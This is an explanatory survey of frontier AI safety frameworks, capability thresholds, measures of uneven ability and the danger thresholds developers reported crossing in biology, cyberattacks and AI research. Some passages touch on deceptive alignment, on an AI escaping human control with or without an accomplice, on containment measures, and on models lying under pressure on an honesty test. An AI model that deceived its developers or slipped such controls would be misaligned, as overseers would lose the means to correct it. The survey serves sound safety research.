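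OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model that can do the second but cannot run an attack from start to finish would therefore still qualify.

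OpenAI's staff send test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For each way the harm could happen, staff choose a safeguard, a measure of how well it works and a target it must meet. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

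Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. This method is close to the argument against "human level" because it leaves out every skill the harm does not require.

In the framework's third version, a model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with past rates, so the evidence can include the pace of Google's own research as well as the model's test scores. At this level, Google DeepMind recommends its third security level for the model's weights, one higher than it recommends for weapons and cyberattacks. It must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system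 is safe enough in a given setting. A governance body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model or uses it internally on a large scale.

The wording "has been used" creates a timing problem. If the company strengthens security only after progress has sped up, the model will already have helped build its successors under weaker security. Testing in advance would give more warning, but the tests would have to predict how much a model's skills would matter in a real research team.

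### One danger, several definitions

In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on thresholds for loss of control. They point to AI research as an example. Anthropic asks whether a model can do a certain job, while Google DeepMind asks whether progress has sped up. The policies METR quotes vary even more.

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
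|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company |
| OpenAI (High) | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with past rates |
| Amazon | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models |

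A system that writes and runs experiments very well but cannot tell which ones are worth running would probably be rated High under OpenAI's framework, and it could cross Google DeepMind's threshold if it sped up research enough. It would not meet Anthropic's definition if an entry-level researcher's job includes choosing some experiments, because a person would still have to do that part. It would not meet Amazon's definition either. When a threshold requires a system to do a whole job, the result depends on the system's weakest relevant skill, just as it does when the minimum rule is applied to a whole profile.

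AI can speed up research substantially before it automates all of the work. Suppose that AI takes over a share *s* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 1 − *s* of the original time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If AI takes over half the work, research goes twice as fast, which the second version of Google DeepMind's framework gave as an example of substantial acceleration. If AI takes over 80 percent, research goes five times as fast, which OpenAI uses as one sign that a model is Critical. OpenAI describes Critical as fully automated research, yet on this calculation people could still be doing a fifth of the work. The real shares would have to be higher, since AI also takes time, but they could stay well below 100 percent.

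Definitions differ in biology as well, partly because companies compare the model with different alternatives. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares it with the research and tools that are public at the time, and Meta asks whether the model *uniquely* makes an attack possible. If a rival had already publicly released an equally helpful model, a new model could count as dangerous under OpenAI's definition but not under Amazon's or Meta's.

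### What still works as a level

Each framework still has grades within a domain, and these also assume an order. OpenAI's High grade for biology concerns novices making known weapons, while its Critical grade includes helping experts develop new ones. A model might become good at design, which helps experts, before it could guide a beginner through laboratory work, even though inventing a weapon is harder for a person than copying one. OpenAI's earlier models are a mild example. According to METR, the company placed o1-preview and o1-mini in a "medium" grade because they could help experts plan known biological threats. It later judged that another system, deep research, was close to giving novices meaningful help.

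Microsoft's framework handles this better because the grade does not depend on which ability appears first. A model is rated High if it gives meaningful help either to an expert developing a new weapon or to someone with moderate training making a known one.

Some safeguards must still cover a whole model. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, so a developer cannot protect the cyber skills more strictly than the biology skills. Microsoft therefore sets security by the most dangerous domain (the maximum rule), applying stronger protection to any model rated High in at least one. Refusals and monitoring can be narrower, because a company can block questions about pathogens while answering questions about software.

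Anthropic's second policy used this difference to split up part of the first policy's ASL-3 package. The revised standard for releasing a model concerns attempts to misuse "the capability in question". The ASL-3 security standard is still a single package for protecting the model's weights.

### What the frameworks share and where they are vague

METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks again. All twelve describe measures to prevent misuse of released models, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, while every policy in METR's 2024 comparison had set them.

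Eight of the twelve say when they would halt development. Only seven include plans for tests that bring out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a threshold gives little protection, since a model may score below it only because the testers did not give it the right tools or instructions.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

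These grades measure the companies' documents more than their conduct. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a threshold can score well even if it is set too high. The graders work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They describe their standard as an aspiration because AI risk management is much younger than the industries they took the standard from.

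Their criticism of the wording is easier to check. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker) without saying how much help is meaningful. Two teams could run the same trial with novices, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework has less precise definitions than the second. It replaced the doubling of research speed with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and two cyber thresholds with one.

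Numerical thresholds do not help much if they are based on the wrong measure. For example, xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This tests how often a model refuses, but does not measure how dangerous its answers would be if someone got around the refusals. The company also accepts a model that lies in up to half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure, a threshold that is precise but not very demanding.

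Some policies also let a company's required safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. They warn that if several companies reason this way, each can cite the others to justify doing less. But under a fixed standard, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one without making the public any safer.

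### Abilities without a threshold

Separate thresholds remove the need to guess when a system will reach human level, but someone must still decide which abilities to track. Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks in its May 2025 version. The company listed them as an ability that needed more investigation and might need stronger safeguards, and it promised to keep testing for it. It also noted that the same skills could help defenders. Under this policy, the jagged system's cyber score of 95 would have triggered a review but no predetermined safeguards.

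OpenAI's first framework included a program for finding new kinds of risk and described its list of risks as almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found that by 2025, nine of the twelve companies made no commitment to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent on this point. A company can therefore follow its framework exactly and still miss a dangerous ability because it isn't on the list.

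Even for familiar abilities, the right threshold may be unclear. Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a system would have to copy itself to escape human control. Google DeepMind researchers first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims, with other forms of deception and persuasion. They later treated it as a separate subject and divided it into parts. Researchers can hardly set a threshold for each ability while they are still changing the list of abilities. Stix and colleagues expect it to remain difficult to forecast the level at which each ability becomes critical for loss of control.

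Stix and colleagues therefore also recommend controlling a system's surroundings. A developer can keep a system out of critical infrastructure, withhold internet access or require a person's approval before it acts, without knowing which dangerous ability will come first. They acknowledge that these limits make a system less useful, and that companies and governments will have growing reasons to relax them as systems improve.

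## 2025 to January 2026: measuring how uneven a system is

Finding out which abilities will become dangerous first requires comparing a system's abilities with one another. Raw test scores don't allow this, since 70 percent may be excellent in a mathematics contest and poor on picture puzzles. Between July 2025 and January 2026, several groups of researchers published ways to put different abilities on a common scale. Groups that compared AI systems with people found large gaps between skills, while those that compared AI systems with each other found that they could predict most of a system's scores from one number.

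### Ten abilities, equally weighted

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a system that reaches the adult standard in all ten scores 100.

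| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten scores did not change. A chart of the totals would show rapid progress toward AGI, but not that one required ability, storing new memories, was still at zero.

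Like any average, the total can hide a dangerously strong ability in one area. Scores are also capped, so a system that surpassed every living mathematician would get the same 10 points for mathematics that GPT-5 already has. Hendrycks and colleagues meant to measure human-level cognition and deliberately left out specialized professional know-how, so they don't score the ability to attack computer networks.

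They preferred basic ability tests to complicated tasks partly because a system can often complete a complicated task by making up for an ability it lacks. This is a good reason when testing whether a system thinks as broadly as a person. The same reason is less helpful for judging danger, because a system that cannot store memories may still do harm by saving notes in a file.

A profile may also change with the test conditions. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes retesting a system after adding delays, removing supporting tools or changing the kinds of question, then correlating the old and new profiles. A correlation below 0.3 would suggest that the first profile measured something fragile. The correlation would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so the proposal includes a separate correction for an overall drop. This check would help a developer that tests a model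 before release and cannot foresee which tools its customers will add.

### A number for unevenness

In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how jagged an AI system's capability profile is. A tester first has to decide what to list. A list of a dozen or so cognitive abilities is easy to take in, but a legislator may not know what a low memory score means for real work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue of them has about 14,000 entries. The tester could also list the tasks people use AI for, but these change quickly.

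The tester then compares the model with people. For task *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the model's score, *μ*ᵢ the average human score and *σ*ᵢ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores are spread. The *z*-score expresses the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

Some models are so far above people at certain tasks that one such score would swamp the others. The method therefore clips each *z*-score at a limit *C*, for example 3:

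*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, *z*ᵢ))

The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is their standard deviation, where *N* is the number of tasks and *m* is the average clipped score:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) · Σ(*z*′ᵢ − *m*)² ]

*J* is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people at every task. It reaches its maximum, *C*, only if half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower one.

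Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models and two tests. The first test was AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest on which they put the human average at 6.24 and the standard deviation at 3.5. The second was ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles cited in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. They put the human average on it at 64.2 percent and the standard deviation at 22.8 points.

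| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z*-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is half of 3.01, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is half of 1.82, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks and also smoother, because it improved more at the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak. Morris and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the method, not as a finding about Gemini or a recommendation of these two tests, and they leave measuring real models to later research.

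The example also shows how much *J* depends on the choice of tests. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a system that made no mistakes on either would still have a *J* of 0.47. *J* also depends on the comparison groups. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME average as that of human experts and the ARC-AGI-1 average simply as human. If they had compared both Gemini models with ordinary adults in mathematics, the models' AIME *z*-scores would presumably have been higher, and so would *J*.

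### What the index hides

*J* measures how far apart the scores are, regardless of which skills they belong to. The hypothetical systems below have *z*-scores, clipped at 3, in three skills.

| Hypothetical system | Cyber | Vision | Planning | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber peak | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 1.47 |
| Vision peak | 0 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.47 |
| Cyber at the limit | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1.70 |
| Cyber far above the limit | 10, clipped to 3 | 0 | −1 | 1.70 |
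| Same, with better vision | 10, clipped to 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.63 |

Swapping the cyber peak for a vision peak leaves *J* at 1.47, although the cyber peak is far more dangerous.

Clipping causes a different problem by hiding how far a system exceeds the limit of 3. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is above that limit. A system at 10 would be far beyond any person, yet it gets the same *J* as a system at 3. Without clipping, its *J* would be 4.97. The *J* in the last row is even more misleading as a warning. That system is much more dangerous in cyber than the system at the limit and is also better at vision, but its lower *J* makes its capabilities look more even.

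Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and that a single number loses detail. They suggest tying the ceiling to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, or using a median-based method. Even with either change, a planner would still need the profile itself, preferably with the unclipped scores, to see which skill had peaked.

### The floor as a warning

Morris and colleagues also describe a rising *capability floor*, the general ability a system shows across all skills, including its weakest. They give no formula for it. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely, because dangerous abilities usually draw on several basic skills. On this view, a developer that sees all of a model's basic skills improving should expect new peaks and test for them.

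But they warn against watching only the floor, because a peak can appear without much change in the skills around it. For example, a sudden gain in finding software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before defenders were prepared. They also suggest that, with the right combination of peaks, a system whose floor is only "Competent" on Google DeepMind's scale might bring risks that people expected only at higher levels.

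*On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, is more critical of using the floor to judge AI. It argues that by the time the worst skill of a very jagged system reaches human level, its average and best skills will be far above it. The essay therefore calls worst performance a lagging indicator and describes judging AI by it as "closer to the opposite of caution", though it may feel cautious. The two positions are compatible, since a rising floor could help predict peaks that do not exist yet and still give no warning of those that do. But Morris and colleagues give reasoning but no data for their claim about the floor. Checking it would take comparable profiles of many successive models.

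The essay also helps in judging their suggestion that a very jagged system may be less able to escape human control on its own. It treats a long task as a chain in which every step has to succeed. If a system succeeds at each of ten steps 99 percent of the time, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time. If its success rate at just one step is 20 percent, it completes the task only 18 percent of the time. If a person takes over that step and succeeds 90 percent of the time, the completion rate rises to 82 percent, so a competent accomplice removes most of the protection that the weak step provided.

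The essay also expects people to redesign work into sequences that suit AI's strengths. A capable system acting alone might find a sequence that avoids its weak step. Morris and colleagues describe another danger of uneven systems, the "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman skill in one domain and little common sense might pursue a narrow instruction without foreseeing the consequences. They call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real risks.

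They also concede that jaggedness may be temporary. If so, *J* should eventually fall toward zero. It appeared to fall between the two Gemini models, but two tests are far too few to establish a trend. *On Jaggedness* describes the opposite trend, with peaks rising while the floor stays well below human level, but it provides no measurements. Morris and colleagues argue that monitoring is worthwhile either way, since systems will be uneven for some time even if they eventually become smooth.

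### Comparing abilities in human working time

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses a different common unit, the 50 percent *time horizon*. This is how long human professionals take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks, and this paper extended the method to nine existing benchmarks.

Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, METR assumed that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with this probability:

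*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The slope *β* measures how strongly a task's length affects its difficulty. If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. At METR's average slope of about 0.6, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR had to assume this slope when only a total score was available, and it warned that the resulting estimates could be far off.

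| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Doubled about as often |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |

A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or 23 months at four months per doubling. This matches METR's estimate that computer use lagged by about two years. If such lags were constant, planners could work out the order in which abilities would arrive. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports a similar ranking of abilities across systems, which also suggests that the order may be predictable.

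Later results for computer use suggest that a lag can shrink quickly. According to TinyFish (2026), a software company summarizing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the best score on OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, rose from 12 to 66 percent in about a year, compared with a human score of 72 percent. Part of the earlier weakness may have been a narrow defect, since the OSWorld paper had traced 75 percent of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. When a single missing skill holds back an ability, the ability can improve abruptly once a developer supplies that skill. Other gaps remain. The same summary reports that a leading model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people.

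METR's evidence also has gaps. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. They hardly test the skills used in management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR said it might later add tests of dangerous capabilities, including CVE-Bench for cyberattacks and ProtocolQA for laboratory work. In its current explanation, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

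The newest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Many cyberattack skills are easy to check, so they might develop early.

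As systems improve, their weaknesses also become harder to find with simple tests. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, calls the model "almost" AGI and says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A profile built from questions that older models got wrong could therefore look smooth even if important gaps remained.

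### One factor behind many benchmarks

The best evidence in favor of levels is that models that rank high in one ability, such as mathematics, also tend to rank high in others, such as coding and reasoning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

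Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first such sum accounts for about half the variation, and all its main weights are positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. Other studies found a stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounts for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one that accounts for 90 percent across 19 models and five benchmarks.

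The Epoch Capabilities Index puts this factor to use. It gives each model *m* one capability score, *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b · (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, reports that these single scores predict benchmark results well, though one number cannot fully describe a model. Zhu (2026) ran the most careful test so far in *One Capability or Many?*, using a leaderboard from July 2026 to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work. When he held out each benchmark in turn, the average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation. A model's general score is therefore quite useful for predicting how it will do on a new test of a familiar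 kind.

Some of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so a wide range of release dates produces high correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the common factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although his sample was too small to be sure that the share had really fallen. He also found that several factors predicted held-out scores slightly better than one index, explaining 81 percent of the variation. This advantage disappeared when he used a different family of statistical models, which fitted the data less well.

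Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, and improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

The difference matters for a safety plan because, in the contingent world, the correlation reflects what developers choose to train, and a company or government that concentrated on cyberattacks could break it. Epoch sees a little evidence for this in the second component of its analysis, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at multi-step computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and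 underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the strength in software persists in recent models. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index.

### Why a strong correlation does not set a threshold

A correlation shows whether two abilities rise together, not when either becomes dangerous. Suppose a system's cyber score is always 20 points above its general score, its biology score is always 20 points below it, and both abilities become dangerous at 80. Both scores correlate perfectly with the general score, but cyber ability becomes dangerous when the general score is 60, and biology ability only when it is 100. A planner who knew both offsets could use the general score to time both sets of safeguards, but finding the offsets requires measuring cyber and biology separately.

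Real correlations are also too weak for precise timing. Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks. Suppose developers released the sampled models evenly over three and a half years and general ability rose steadily, so that one standard deviation equals about a year of progress. A correlation of *r* then leaves an error of √(1 − *r*²)/*r* years, which is about six months at 0.90. If the errors are normally distributed, roughly one system in six would have an ability at least six months earlier than its general score suggested. At 0.46, the lowest correlation Epoch found, the error is almost two years.

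These studies support ranking AI systems against each other more than they support the label "human-level". Gemini 2.5 Pro was well above the human average in the mathematics contest and well below it on the visual puzzles, so no single point on the human scale describes it. The units of a general index are uncertain too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the statistician's assumptions. Ten more points therefore need not mean the same increase in ability, let alone in danger, at different places on the scale. Any plan that relies on a general measure such as perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) has the same problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist favors perplexity as a basis for coordinating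 a slowdown.

Most of the benchmarks behind the common factor do not test dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to calculate a separate cyber score. Epoch scales its software and mathematics scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a sudden jump but not which field has progressed faster over the years. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a cyber score but no general score, because Epoch had too few of its results on other benchmarks.

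## May 2025 to September 2026: which danger thresholds were crossed, and in what order

The main evidence for the order in which dangerous abilities arrive is developers' decisions under their frontier safety frameworks, because general benchmarks say little about those abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

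The table uses three labels for these decisions. A *finding* is a developer's conclusion that a model has reached a threshold. A *precaution* means that the developer added safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached one. An *alert* is a warning line that Google DeepMind sets below a threshold to give itself time to prepare.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Status |
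|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Precaution |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | First level for cyberattacks | Alert |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | First level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert |
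| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Finding |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1: help for beginners with known chemical or biological weapons | Finding |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2: a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Not reached |
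| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI progress at twice its earlier pace | Finding, based on expected future models |

### Why the dates do not rank the abilities

The table shows when companies had to act, but not which ability was strongest at the time, because thresholds in different domains are not equally demanding. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice, who still does all the physical work. To reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it must be able to attack well-protected systems with no human help. If OpenAI had set the cyber threshold as low as the biology one, cyber might have come first. At Google DeepMind, the alert for cyberattacks did come before the one for weapons.

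The dates are harder to compare because developers sometimes act as a precaution. A developer with poor tests is less able to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, so it has to act earlier than one with good tests, even if their models are identical. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes that year to the company's thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

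Some crossings are missing from the table because the developer had not defined a threshold. Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks in 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) still reports cyber tests separately from the evaluations that Anthropic's policy requires, and it describes the model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any the company has released. An equally strong OpenAI model might have had its own row.

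### Biology: safeguards before proof

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but expected that a model in the near future might. It activated them for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them, explaining that this would let it develop, test and refine the protections before it depended on them. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

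Anthropic's policy required it to apply the higher standard unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible because it is much harder to prove that an ability is absent than that it is present. One successful demonstration shows that a model can help a novice, but a failed one may only show that the testers prompted the model badly or gave the novice too little time. A good laboratory trial takes months, and by then the company may have released another model.

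The precaution also imposed a fairly small burden because Anthropic kept part of it narrow. Classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers) block extended help with weapons, but the company did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions. Protection of the weights had to cover the whole model and included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them through a slow connection, giving the company more time to notice.

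OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A randomized trial with models of that period suggests that the help was still modest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together modeled a procedure used in virology. The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group had help from language models, and the other relied on the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core procedure, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

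The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps before they failed.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a substantial effect on how many people completed the whole procedure. By a standard calculation, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 percent. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would probably have missed it. The results count against the stronger fear that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. They also show why a model's high scores on written biology questions are weak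 evidence about what people can do in a laboratory with its help.

Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have added safeguards before the danger arrived, which is better for a cautious plan than adding them too late. The trial is too old to show whether the danger had arrived by 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer presented the lower threshold as an open question. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (CB-1). It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons (CB-2). It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

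Anthropic still put its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model as working well with scientific literature but having weak judgment, especially about which ideas are feasible. Its abilities are thus uneven even within a single domain. Poor judgment about feasibility matters less to a beginner following a known method than to an expert looking for a new one. This difference may explain why help with known weapons came first, as both Anthropic and OpenAI had assumed when they graded their thresholds.

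### Cyberattacks: 32 steps in a row

Researchers can test cyber abilities much faster, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test them. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with a first look around it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

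The result is impressive because errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need about a 96 percent chance of success at each one to finish three runs in ten. The seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total. A model that could write clever code but lost track of its plan after an hour would not have produced these results.

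However, the model finished three of only ten runs, so its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for an intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. It assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High too. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached that level. No developer resolved its doubts about biology thresholds nearly as quickly.

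OpenAI relied on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

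Human experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This test is closer to real conditions than a benchmark, though the evidence still comes from the developer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese telling reporters that the model could do such work across many protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

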